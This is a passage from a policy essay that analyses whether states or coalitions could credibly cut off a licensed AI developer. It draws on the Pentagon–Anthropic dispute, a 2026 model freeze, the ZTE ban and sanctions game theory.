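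Low prices also make a supplier more expensive to cut off. US federal agencies could get Claude for one dollar per user under an offer that was due to expire at the end of October. The agreement that replaced it, between Anthropic and the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, gives them a 40% discount with no minimum spend. A licensee that foresaw a dispute with its regulators could offer discounts to protect itself, giving up some revenue from ministries now to make a cutoff more expensive for them later. But software companies often discount to win customers, and there's no need to suppose any other motive in Anthropic's case.

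Much of the dependence Barnett describes would not appear in procurement records. Investors fund data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving. People come to use AI systems as assistants and companions, or hope for medical breakthroughs from them, and some of this hope may rest on benefits that companies have promised but not delivered. Governments may then face popular opposition to any restraint. Barnett considers such dependence difficult to reverse, but weak deterrence reversible. If he is right, a state that has let its dependence grow will need more than braver leaders to regain its credibility.

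Barnett also thinks that dependence on AI companies and their political influence reinforce each other. A company with many users can mobilise more people when it lobbies, and successful lobbying brings it more users. In a licensing dispute, this would make a cutoff politically harder for the government even if the material loss stayed the same. A cutoff could also become politically easier, since he expects job losses and criminal misuse of AI to reduce public support.

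His argument fits licensing imperfectly because it concerns society's dependence on AI as a whole, whereas a cutoff removes one developer and leaves its rivals in business. A country that can't do without AI may still be able to do without a particular company if it has kept its systems easy to move to another. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a good test of how easy such a switch is.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

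Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in the summer of 2025, and Claude was the first model the Pentagon brought into its classified networks. The two sides then clashed over the terms because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

One official conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because other companies' models were behind in specialised government work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) quotes a senior official who expected the separation to be very painful and said that the Pentagon would make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand".

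Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the break with Anthropic on 27 February 2026. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, he formally found on 3 March that Claude posed a significant "supply chain risk" and that an urgent national security interest required immediate action. The department's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and forbade contractors to use them in defence work.

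Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) describes military users who thought Claude was better than the alternatives and were slow to give it up, and others who prepared to return to it once the dispute was over. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's announcement, and analysts were using Claude to sort intelligence through Maven, a data platform that the software company Palantir runs for the Pentagon. The Pentagon missed its deadline in late August. Claude was still supporting operations against Iran in the week before 5 October, when the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to the BBC report on MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

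The courts disagreed about the designation. The federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend it while hearing the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought a limited financial loss to one company weighed less than the danger of courts managing how the military obtained AI during a war. On 27 August a district court in California set aside a parallel designation under another law, because that law covers sabotage by an adversary and Anthropic had only enforced its contract terms in good faith. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked for a rehearing, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

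The Pentagon carried out its threat about five weeks late. One explanation is that it depended on the supplier's systems. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that the time it took showed that such systems are not "just plug and play". But the legal position may explain it just as well. The California ruling came in the week of the deadline, and ten days after the Washington court ruled in its favour, the department announced that it had finished. The BBC could not establish the reason for the delay.

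The Pentagon's decision to allow six months for the removal is better evidence of its losses. It had declared the product an urgent danger but kept using it in a war, so either it thought immediate removal would be worse or it didn't believe in the danger. The second is a real possibility. A few days before the break, Hegseth had proposed invoking the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, and the department kept negotiating a contract with the company afterwards. The California court also found that the government had been retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism.

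Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in a television interview in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). The department's users now choose among models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Sankar has an interest in saying the change went smoothly, because Palantir sells the ability to switch between models. He was also speaking after the Pentagon had worked on the replacement for seven months while Claude was still running. Even so, his account is evidence against the prediction of 18 months, and it suggests that an organisation can recover from losing its preferred model if several good ones remain on the market.

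A typical enforcing state would find it harder to cut off a supplier than the Pentagon did. The Pentagon was punishing a company from its own country, so it had no host state to fear and no foreign trade to lose, and the replacements also came from American companies. It faced only a weaker product and the work of switching, which make up 8 of the 12 points in year three of the example. It also had a stronger motive than upholding a testing rule, since officials wanted to make Anthropic suffer.

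The government did retreat outside the Pentagon. In February the Trump administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but by October civilian agencies were getting the discount described above. Anthropic estimates that the agreement could save the government $1 billion. That isn't strong evidence that the government's own losses changed its mind, because the estimate is the seller's and the California court had ruled against the wider restrictions in August. By October Trump was also on better terms with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and had received him at the White House twice in one week.

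### The freeze of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone instead of sorting its customers by nationality. Mythos 5 is a powerful cybersecurity system, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards for general use. Researchers, reportedly at Amazon, had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic considered the flaw too narrow to justify a shutdown.

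The department lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic promised to search for security weaknesses and deal with them, to tell the government about any malicious activity it found, and to contribute to standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5*. It would also give federal authorities its most advanced models to test before release, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

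Several news outlets attributed the reversal to industry criticism and to fears that foreign rivals would gain ground while a leading American model was unavailable. If they were right, the government backed down because the order was hurting its own country. The Next Web, however, describes this explanation as analysis rather than an official account, and no official seems to have confirmed it.

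The government's own account fits the timing at least as well. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that in the first days an official said Fable 5 had to remain locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, which could happen within weeks. In late June the department let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, several days before it allowed the public to use Fable 5. Organisations that defend important networks would naturally come first if the purpose was to prepare them. But a government that badly wanted the product back would have done the same, so the order of events doesn't show which explanation is right.

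Another rival explanation is that Anthropic's concessions satisfied officials that the danger was under control, in which case the order worked. But most of the concessions concern Anthropic's future conduct, and they don't show that it had fixed the flaw by 30 June. It would help to know whether government testers tried the original method again before the models returned.

The government was still deciding when developers could release their models after its order against Anthropic ended, which suggests that the cost of the order had not alarmed it. OpenAI agreed to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request on 26 June, while the order was still in force. The administration allowed a full release in early July, after the order had ended, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

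The freeze was a weak test of dependence. Both models were new, so customers had little time to build their work around them, and Anthropic's earlier models stayed available throughout. The freeze also differed from punishing a licensee, because the government had published no threshold that Fable 5 had crossed. Transformer called the decision arbitrary and found it hard to tell whether the motive was safety or hostility towards Anthropic.

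For other governments, the freeze was more like a trial run of a cutoff. Their agencies lost two products because of a decision the host state made without them. To estimate the harm a cutoff would do, a state could start by asking its agencies what stopped working between 12 June and 1 July, how long they took to find a substitute, and which of them had not known they were using the models.

### ZTE and the pull of the host state

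The American ban on supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, shows how much a host state can add to the cost. In 2017 ZTE admitted breaking US law by shipping American technology to Iran and North Korea, and agreed to a penalty of up to 1.19 billion dollars. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved, and banned American companies from supplying it for seven years. ZTE depended on American parts, and on 9 May it announced that it had stopped its main operations.

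Four days later Trump wrote on Twitter that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE back into business quickly. In June the Commerce Department announced a settlement. ZTE would pay a $1 billion fine and place another $400 million in escrow, which it would forfeit if it broke the terms. It also had to replace its board and senior managers and, for ten years, accept compliance monitors chosen by the department. The department lifted the ban on 13 July, less than three months after imposing it.

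In ZTE's case the government was cutting off a customer, so the country lost sales. Acacia Communications, for example, which made optical components and earned about 30% of its revenue from ZTE, lost about a third of its market value in one day. Trump himself pointed out that ZTE bought many of its parts from American companies. In the same message he said that his decision reflected the trade deal he was negotiating with China and his personal relationship with Xi.

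Pressure from China seems to explain the timing of the reversal better than the suppliers' losses do, although Trump's message gave both reasons. Investors could see the losses on the day the ban was announced, but the administration held firm for another four weeks. During that time China pressed for relief for ZTE in trade talks, and Washington wanted Chinese help before Trump's June meeting with the North Korean leader.

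The administration could also reply that it hadn't retreated. ZTE, close to collapse, had accepted a large fine and American monitors in its offices, whereas a bankrupt ZTE would have paid nothing and obeyed nobody. Many senators, who had the same information about American suppliers as the president but weren't negotiating with Xi, were unconvinced. In June the Senate passed a defence bill that would have restored the ban, but Congress dropped the provision from the final version.

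### American pressure on European enforcement

In all three cases the enforcing government was the American one, which did not need other governments to act with it and has many substitute suppliers at home. The European Union is more like an ordinary enforcing state. It applies its own rules to large American technology companies, and their host state objects. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum telling officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations that he regarded as unfair to American companies. That August he threatened to impose further tariffs and restrict exports of American chips to countries that had digital taxes or digital rules.

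The European Commission, which enforces the rules, kept imposing fines. In April 2025 it fined Apple 500 million euros and Meta 200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a law on competition in digital services. In September it fined Google 2.95 billion euros for abusing its position in advertising technology, and in December it fined the social network X 120 million under the Digital Services Act, which covers harmful content and transparency. The United States responded to the Google fine by threatening a trade investigation. After the X fine it refused visas to a former European commissioner, Thierry Breton, and four other people.

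American pressure may have influenced how the Commission enforced its rules, even though it didn't stop enforcement. The Commission reportedly postponed the Google decision by several days after its own trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected. The fines on Apple and Meta were also far below the legal maximum of 10% of worldwide turnover. American pressure isn't needed to explain their size, because the companies' obligations had applied for only about a year and the Commission said it had considered the gravity and duration of the breaches. Cases that the Commission decided not to open would be the best evidence of American influence, but outsiders can't count them.

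A fine also harms the enforcer much less than a cutoff does. Europeans kept using their iPhones and Google while the Commission punished the companies, so the Commission's main risk was retaliation, which accounts for 2 of the 12 points in year three of the example. If it cut off an American AI developer that European hospitals relied on, it would also have to accept the other 10 points.

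## Why a group of enforcing states may fail to act together

A cutoff depends on other states much more than a fine does. The European Commission could fine Google without asking whether Japan would do the same, but a ban in one country may hardly affect a breach that neighbouring countries keep funding.

Suppose three states have promised to cut off the licensee. The breach does each of them 8 points of harm a year, and a state that cuts off the licensee loses 5 points by doing so, as at signing. In the earlier example one state's cutoff ended the harm, but here each cutoff ends only a third of the harm to every state, perhaps because the licensee runs the untested model on a smaller scale as it loses customers. A state that joins avoids about 2.7 points of harm but loses 5 from its own cutoff. It ends up 2.3 points worse off whatever the others do, so nobody joins and each state loses 8.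 If all three joined, each would lose only 5.

Each cutoff benefits the group as a whole, because one state loses 5 points and the three states are spared a combined loss of 8. But the state that gives up the 5 points gets only a third of the benefit. Thompson draws on the social theorist Jon Elster's description of punishment as a public good, which people benefit from whether or not they helped to provide it.

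The states can also fail to act together when none of them wants to free-ride. Suppose the licensee would keep the untested model online worldwide as long as any one of the three markets covered its running costs. The harm then ends only if all three states act. The table gives each state's total loss, in points per year, in both cases.

| States that impose a cutoff | Each cutoff ends a third of the harm: loss if acting | Loss if staying out | Harm ends only if all three act: loss if acting | Loss if staying out |
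|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8 | – | 8 |
| One | 10.3 | 5.3 | 13 | 8 |
| Two | 7.7 | 2.7 | 13 | 8 |
| All three | 5 | – | 5 | – |

In the all-or-nothing case, a state that expects the other two to act should act too, because staying out would raise its loss from 5 to 8. Joint action can therefore be stable without outside pressure. But joint inaction is just as stable, since a state that acts without the others adds 5 to its loss and gets nothing in return.

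Which of these happens depends on what the states expect of one another. If a state thinks both partners will act with probability *P*, joining saves it 8*P* on average and costs 5, so it joins if *P* is at least 5/8, or 62.5%. If the partners decide independently, the state must be about 79% sure that each will act (0.79 × 0.79 ≈ 0.625). In a group of ten where every member had to act, it would need to be about 95% sure of each of the other nine.

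### How many states the agreement should wait for

The signatories can reduce this risk with a *participation threshold*, a clause under which nobody has to impose the cutoff until a stated number of states have committed to it. A state can then pledge without fear of acting alone. If the threshold is three, the clause also discourages free-riding, because a state that refuses stops the whole cutoff and loses 8, rather than the 5 it would lose by pledging.

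A threshold of two works less well where each cutoff ends a third of the harm. Two states would go ahead, each losing 7.7 instead of the 8 it would lose if no state acted. The third would lose only 2.7, so each state would prefer to be the one that stays out.

A threshold of three is weaker because two states can gain a little by acting on their own. If one state refuses to join, the other two would do slightly better to drop the threshold and act as a pair, and the refuser can count on this. If the cutoff cost 6 points instead of 5, the pair would lose 8.7 each by acting, so they would stand down without the third state. A somewhat more expensive cutoff can therefore be easier to organise.

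To set the threshold, the negotiators should first find the smallest group of states that would gain by acting. They can do this by dividing the cost of a cutoff by the harm that one cutoff removes from each state, and rounding up. If a cutoff costs 5, the smallest group is two states (5/2.7 ≈ 1.9), and if it costs 6, the smallest group is three. A threshold below this number commits states to an action that harms them. A higher threshold can stop more of the harm, but only if the members would refuse to go ahead without the last state. By year three, when a cutoff costs 12, the group would need five states, and there are only three. Even if all three acted, each would lose 12 instead of 8, so no threshold would help.

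### Backfilling

The arithmetic so far leaves out the licensee's ability to replace lost sales by selling more to customers it can still reach. *Backfilling* happens when a state that stays out takes over the trade that others give up. Suppose the licensee's loss of 20 points from a full cutoff is split equally among the three markets, at about 6.7 each, and that it saves 6 points by breaking the rules. If one state cuts it off, the licensee gains from the breach if it recovers more than 10% of the lost sales elsewhere. That threshold rises to 55% if two states cut it off and 70% if all three do.

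An AI developer may find it unusually easy to replace the customers it loses when a state punishes it. If it is short of computing power, it can give the capacity that one country's hospitals were using to customers on its waiting list. Companies in the enforcing states may also keep buying through a foreign subsidiary.

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000), the political scientist Daniel Drezner describes how backfilling defeated the American embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union after the invasion of Afghanistan. Eight days after President Carter announced the embargo, Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised to limit their own sales. All of them thought they would be better off if the Soviet Union was punished, and even Argentina, the most reluctant, went along because it believed the others would. A few days later the Soviets offered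 Argentina 25% above the market price. Argentina withdrew, and in April 1980 it signed a five-year contract. Australia and then Canada increased their sales too. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain that year, and President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office.

The embargo was a refusal to sell, while a cutoff under a licence is mainly a refusal to buy. But like the Soviets, the licensee could offer one wavering government a very good price.

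The other members could threaten to punish a state that breaks ranks, for example with a tariff. Drezner doubts that they would carry out this threat, because it is time-inconsistent. The coalition gains by making the threat, but once a member has left, a tariff harms the states that impose it and may drive the defector closer to the licensee. Somebody would then have to punish the states that didn't impose the tariff, and so on.

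Thompson is less pessimistic. Citing work by the economist Michihiro Kandori, he argues that in repeated dealings even selfish states may punish those who break social rules, for fear that breaches will spread and cooperation will collapse. That fear could stop the regress, but it is strongest while the regime still looks healthy, because once two or three members are openly buying from the offender, the others have less cooperation to protect.

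### What happened to earlier coalitions

Drezner wanted to explain why sanctions by several countries seemed to work no better than sanctions by one. At least four earlier studies had found the least cooperation in the successful cases, and no statistical test had found a significant positive link between cooperation and success. These results were puzzling because a coalition leaves the target with fewer countries to turn to, which should make sanctions more effective.

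Drezner used a data set on sanctions between 1914 and 1990 compiled by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. His main tests cover 110 cases. In 61 of them no other country helped the state that led the sanctions, and only 10 involved significant cooperation. He measured results by how far the target met the public demand and by how large its concession was, since meeting half of a big demand can be a larger concession than meeting all of a small one.

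Drezner's tests did not support two possible explanations. The first was that states look for allies mainly in the hardest disputes, where the target was never going to yield. Cooperation should then have been more common in territorial disputes and in disputes between hostile countries, but he found no significant link with either. The second was that a coalition has to rally around a principle and then can't compromise. In 1990, for instance, the states opposing Iraq had to reject its offer to leave all of Kuwait except two islands. If this were the usual problem, disputes over sovereignty should have attracted more support from international organisations and lasted longer. He found no significant effect, although one simple comparison came close.

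The remaining explanation was weak enforcement, which could happen because private traders smuggle or because governments change their minds. Smuggling doesn't seem to be the main cause, because coalitions still did real damage. Sanctions cost the target about 1% of its national income when the leading state acted alone, 3.6% when cooperation was significant, and 3.3% when there was significant cooperation but no international organisation was involved. Yet coalitions without an organisation won smaller concessions than a single state did, other things being equal, and this result was significant at the 1% level.

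Drezner attributes this to *backsliding*. Governments join, then face growing pressure from their own exporters, and one departure sets off others. The target foresees this and waits. A licensee could reason the same way. Suppose it expects to sell in the three markets for five more years, and would lose 30 points over that time by obeying the rules or 20 points a year under a full cutoff. It would then do better to hold out if the coalition collapsed within 18 months. The grain embargo, by comparison, lasted about 15 months.

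When an international organisation had called for or enforced the sanctions, cooperation was associated with larger concessions. Drezner concludes that coalitions with such backing do better than a state acting alone, and coalitions without it do worse. His results support the second claim much better than the first. On the scale of his statistical model, the size of the concession is about 1.8 lower for a broad coalition without an organisation than for a single state, and about 0.5 higher for a broad coalition with one. On his other measure, the extent to which the target met the demand, a broad coalition with an organisation has an advantage of only about 0.2 over a single state. These comparisons hold the damage to the target constant, so they leave out the benefit of the extra damage a coalition does. Still, he tested whether an organisation helps a coalition, and did not separately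 test whether an organised coalition does better than a single state.

There are other reasons for caution. An organisation had backed the sanctions in only 24 cases, and organisations may tend to back sanctions their members already agree on. That agreement, rather than the backing, would then explain the success. Drezner's statistics also don't measure backsliding directly. His measure of cooperation records what states promised at the start, and he infers from the poor results that many of them didn't keep cooperating.

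Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), one of the best-known books on the subject, assumes that a state will probably fail if it imposes sanctions without help. Drezner's results contradict that assumption, but the two mostly address different questions. Martin asks how a leading state gets others to join, while Drezner asks what their joining achieves. Drezner reports that Martin found that winning support takes a lot of money and diplomatic effort from the leading state, and that cooperation spreads because each state gains more by joining when more have already joined. Drezner adds that withdrawal can spread in the same way, as it did after Argentina withdrew.

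If Martin is right about contagion, real coalitions resemble the all-or-nothing case in the table more than the other case, where joining is worth 2.7 points however many others have joined. That would be fairly good news for a licensing regime, because many states would be failing to act out of doubt about their partners, and doubts are easier to remove than a conflict of interest.

### What a shared judgement adds

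In Drezner's account, an organisation keeps a coalition together mostly by reassuring its members. Regular meetings let each government see that the others are standing firm. A government under pressure from its exporters can reply that a mandate binds it, and leaving the coalition becomes more damaging because it also weakens an organisation the government values for other reasons. During the dispute over North Korea's nuclear programme in 1993 and 1994, Japan was reluctant to impose sanctions without United Nations backing, partly because its political parties had embarrassing financial links with an association of Korean residents. One analyst Drezner quotes thought any domestic harm from confronting that association would be small compared with the harm from affronting the UN.

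Thompson's argument concerns governments outside the coalition, whose opposition lowered the payoff from a sanction in his game. An institution makes them less likely to object because it settles what an ambiguous rule means and whether somebody broke it. Going to an institution also reveals something about a state's motives, because the process is slow and brings conditions and scrutiny, which a state that only wanted to protect its own AI company would probably rather avoid. A formal court does this best, but Thompson thinks even a weak institution can give governments a common assessment to unite behind.

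Shared judgement and reassurance solve different problems. In the earlier example, the enforcing state lost 2 points to opposition from other governments, and a shared judgement would remove that loss. But a state that gains 2.7 from a cutoff and loses 5 would still come out behind. Reassurance would make acting worthwhile in the all-or-nothing case if it made each member more than 79% confident in the others. A participation threshold also needs a judge, since states that have pledged to act together on a breach must agree that one has occurred.

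*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the largest models and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The paper concedes that testing is an immature science and can't certify a system as safe. That would make it hard for the institutes to agree that a model was too dangerous to sell. They could agree much more easily that a developer had refused to let testers in, so a rule about testing gives a coalition a firmer basis for a joint cutoff than a rule about danger.

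### The proposal for middle powers

In October 2026 Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed a coalition of roughly this kind in a Project Syndicate commentary, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They want middle powers (countries with some international influence but less power than the United States or China) to make access to their combined markets conditional on agreed safety rules, including mandatory testing before release and independent audits. The coalition would also pool money for safety institutes and share testing facilities. They mention India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union, and suggest that the group agree on an agenda before the Geneva AI summit in June 2027.

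A condition on market entry is easier to enforce than a cutoff of products already in use. A hospital doesn't depend on a model it has never used, so banning a new release disrupts it less than withdrawing a model it has used for three years. Enforcement is harder when an established developer stops obeying and the coalition has to remove products that people use every day.

LaForge and Orr point out that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed closer coordination and an international AI agency. That support doesn't show that they would accept losses. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes September's joint statement as "just a call to action", and neither Japan nor India signed it. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argues that people worried about AI safety should stop pressing these countries to join in global governance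 and appeal to their national interests instead. Global governance and national interests needn't conflict, but in the table a state's own interest keeps it from joining.

Cutting off the developer would hurt some enforcing states more than others. The United States and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to *Capability club* by ECFR, a European foreign-policy think tank, so most of the coalition would lose a supplier they can't replace at home. Countries that have their own data centres and can run open-weight models would lose least. The Economist's *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China* recommends local data centres as insurance for this reason, but adds that much of the world is far behind.

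Some states would also have more to fear from the host state than others. The Economist says the Trump administration has used its allies' military dependence as leverage in negotiations and might one day use their dependence on AI. If the licensee were American, Japan and South Korea, which rely on American forces for their defence, would therefore be likely to stop enforcing first. They would be much more likely to keep enforcing against a Chinese licensee. In that case, Brazil or South Africa, which have close trade ties to China, might be the first to stop.

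India's position is less clear. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* suggests that competition for markets between Washington and Beijing gives India leverage. That competition also gives each of them a reason to offer India a separate deal. The political analyst Ian Bremmer (2026) expects the two powers to draw countries across the developing world into bilateral arrangements on infrastructure, digital systems and security that will be hard to undo. A government that has signed one has much to lose by joining a cutoff.

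Canada, another obvious member, may be drawn towards the host state in a different way. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that at a June 2026 meeting in Ottawa, one policy adviser said nothing would happen if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, so the adviser proposed building a coalition of middle powers. The same week, Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead an AI coalition. Such a coalition would be unlikely to cut off an American developer against Washington's wishes.

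### What it would cost to keep a reluctant state in

Reassurance won't keep a state in a coalition if that state would lose by joining even when everyone else stood firm. For such cases, Drezner mentions that an international organisation can channel payments to wavering members. The United States forgave large debts to win and keep support for the sanctions against Iraq, and Jordan, Turkey and other neighbours of Iraq received compensation.

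Suppose a cutoff costs three states 2, 4 and 9 points instead of 5 each, because the third relies on the licensee far more than the others do. If the harm ends only when all three act, the third state would lose 9 points by joining and 8 by refusing. The other two would gain 6 and 4 points from the cutoff, so they could pay the third a little over 1 point a year to join and still come out ahead. If each cutoff instead ends a third of the harm, the payment isn't worth making, because the third state's cutoff would spare the group 8 points and cost 9. The other two should then go ahead without it.

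Compensation also protects the coalition against bribes. With the original numbers, a cost of 5 each and a threshold of three, any one state can stop the cutoff by refusing, but would give up 3 points. The licensee could therefore buy a refusal for slightly more than 3, perhaps through a steep discount or a promise to build a data centre, which is less than the 6 it would lose by obeying. But the other two states also gain 3 each from the cutoff. If they offered all of that to the wavering state, the licensee would have to offer more than 9, and would do better to obey.

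This works only if points are worth the same to everybody and the other two states would actually pay. It also gives every member a reason to appear reluctant. The bidder might be the host state, which could value preventing the precedent at far more than 9 points because a successful cutoff would threaten its whole AI industry. The coalition could admit more states than the threshold requires, so that buying one refusal would not stop the cutoff. But each member would then know that the cutoff could go ahead without it, and would be tempted to free-ride.

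The middle powers have no member as rich as the United States was when it paid for support against Iraq. The European Union comes closest. If the Commission could ban a model for all 27 countries, the EU would count as a single member and there would be fewer governments to reassure. Drezner writes that "a small and sturdy stick is better than a large and brittle one," which suggests that the EU with two or three committed partners would be more credible than a long list of signatories.

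By year three, payments between members can't help. Each of the three states would lose 12 points a year by a cutoff and 8 by ignoring the breach, so none would have anything to spare for the others. Together they would need 12 points a year from outside to make a cutoff no worse than ignoring the breach. Compensation in kind might still work, because it would reduce the loss from a cutoff. Members could build shared data centres, keep open-weight models running on them, and give capacity to whichever member a cutoff hurt most. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises these countries against seeking self-sufficiency or severing valuable partnerships, and this reserve would require neither until a breach occurred. Joint action would benefit the members only if the reserve reduced each one's loss from a cutoff from 12 points to below 8.

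## Whether the punishment survives an offer to settle

Suppose the three member states trust one another and all impose the cutoff in the first year, when each loses only 5 points by doing so. A month later, the licensee offers to withdraw the untested model, run the tests and obey the rules from then on if the states restore its licence.

Normal trade with an obedient licensee is worth 10 points a year to each state. The breach did 8 points of harm, which left 2. A cutoff by all three states ends the harm but loses 5 points, which leaves 5, so the states were right to prefer it to doing nothing. Taking the licensee back restores the full 10, so every state now prefers to forgive, and so does the licensee. The threat of a cutoff was credible when the alternative was an unpunished breach, but it no longer is now that the states can return to normal trade.

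The licensee can work this out before it breaks any rule. Skipping testing for a year saves it 6 points. In a year of cutoff it loses 20 points, which is 14 more than in a year of obeying, or about 1.2 more a month. If it expects the states to forgive it within five months, it can expect to gain by cheating.

### What makes a punishment renegotiation-proof

Economists study threats of this kind with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice again and again with no fixed last round. The simplest case in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players get 2 points each per round if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the other loses 1.

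Suppose the two players agree that if either cheats, both will cheat forever. Neither would depart from this punishment alone, because a player who expects the other to cheat loses 1 by cooperating. So the threat is subgame-perfect. But carrying it out gives each player 0, when each could get 2 by cooperating. Farrell and Maskin think the players would talk, overlook the cheating and go back to cooperating, and a player who foresees that has no reason to fear the punishment.

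A stricter requirement is that an agreement be *weakly renegotiation-proof*. This means that it is subgame-perfect and that, among all the courses of play it prescribes after different histories, none is strictly better for both players than another. Otherwise players on the worse course would switch to the better one, which they already believe to be workable. Put simply, a punishment is *renegotiation-proof* if the punishers would not prefer to call it off by agreement. A cutoff that the states could end by restoring normal trade fails this test.

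Some punishments survive an offer to settle. In the prisoner's dilemma, the offender can do penance by cooperating for a while as the victim cheats. The victim gets 3 a round instead of 2, so has no reason to stop early. The offender loses 1 a round but accepts this because refusing would restart the penance.

Farrell and Maskin also give a general condition. Let player 1 be the offender and player 2 the punisher, and let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be what they get per round when both keep the agreement. If the players are patient, the agreement is weakly renegotiation-proof when there is a way of punishing player 1 for which

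*c* < *v*₁ and *g* ≥ *v*₂,

and a similar way of punishing player 2. Here *c* is the most the offender could get in a round by ignoring its part in the punishment, and *g* is what the punisher gets by carrying it out. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in the proof and repaired it with slightly more demanding conditions. For an enforcing state, *v*₂ is 10 and a cutoff gives a *g* of 5, so the second inequality fails by a wide margin.

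A weakly renegotiation-proof agreement can still be worse for both players than another such agreement. A stricter version of the test rules out agreements with this flaw, but sometimes no agreement passes it. Farrell and Maskin found such a case with two firms that compete on price.

### Barrett's limit on the number of countries

The economist Scott Barrett applied the idea to treaties. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994), he used two models and found in both that treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource. The argument is easiest to follow in a later working paper, *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998).

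Suppose *z* countries out of *N* cooperate, for example by cutting pollution. A country that cooperates gets −*c* + *dz*, and one that doesn't gets *bz*. Here *c* is the cost of cooperating, and *d* and *b* are what each cooperating country adds to the payoff of the others that cooperate and of those that don't. If one country defects, it must later cooperate alone for as long as it defected, while the others pollute. Each of the others then gets *b* in every round of the punishment. If they overlooked the offence, everyone would cooperate and each would get −*c* + *dN*. They will carry out the punishment only if *b* is at least as large as that, which means

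*N* ≤ (*b* + *c*)/*d*.

The more countries that punish, the more each one gives up, because each loses the benefit of the others' cooperation. With *b* and *d* both 3 and *c* equal to 4, three countries would get 5 each by cooperating and only 3 each by punishing. They would therefore forgive, so the agreement can hold together only two countries.

With *b* and *d* both 1 and *c* equal to 149, as many as 150 countries can sustain full cooperation, but each gains only 1 point from it. If the cost *c* fell to 100, each of the 150 would gain 50 points from full cooperation, but an agreement could hold at most 101 of them. Barrett's best-known result is that nearly all the world's countries can sustain a treaty of this kind only when it doesn't achieve much. The published article, *A Theory of Full International Cooperation* (Barrett 1999), adds that no fixed number of countries is too many,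 since the limit depends on the problem.

A study from the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, finds the same pattern when it applies this test to rich countries that pay poorer ones to conserve wild species. In one simulation, an agreement could hold only three countries together, although full cooperation among 20 would have produced a gain of 1,823 units. In another, an agreement could hold 71 together, but the gain was 0.02.

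Barrett then assumes that every state that signs keeps its promises, which removes the problem of compliance, but states can still refuse to sign. In an example with five countries, two sign and the other three free-ride. He concludes that deterring free-riders is the real constraint, since a threat strong enough to keep a state from leaving would also keep it from cheating.

VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* claims that climate negotiators have confirmed Barrett's prediction that treaties will be either broad but shallow or deep but narrow. Countries have indeed found it easier to sign climate treaties than to make them demanding. But voters' dislike of expensive fuel could explain that just as well, so the theory's mechanism needs separate evidence.

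Barrett's limit doesn't apply directly to licensing. The countries he describes punish by ceasing to cut pollution themselves. A licensing regime would resemble this if states answered one breach by letting all their own developers skip tests, which nobody is likely to suggest. Each state loses 5 points from a cutoff whether three states take part or thirty, so adding states doesn't by itself make forgiveness more tempting. The temptation to forgive does carry over, and it would exist even with a single enforcing state.

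Barrett's own example of a treaty that escaped the limit also supports targeted penalties. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, allows trade sanctions against countries that stay outside it, and he credits these with deterring free-riders. He adds that the protocol was a fairly easy case, because industrial countries had so much to gain from a ban that they would have imposed one alone.

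### Making the licensee pay for its return

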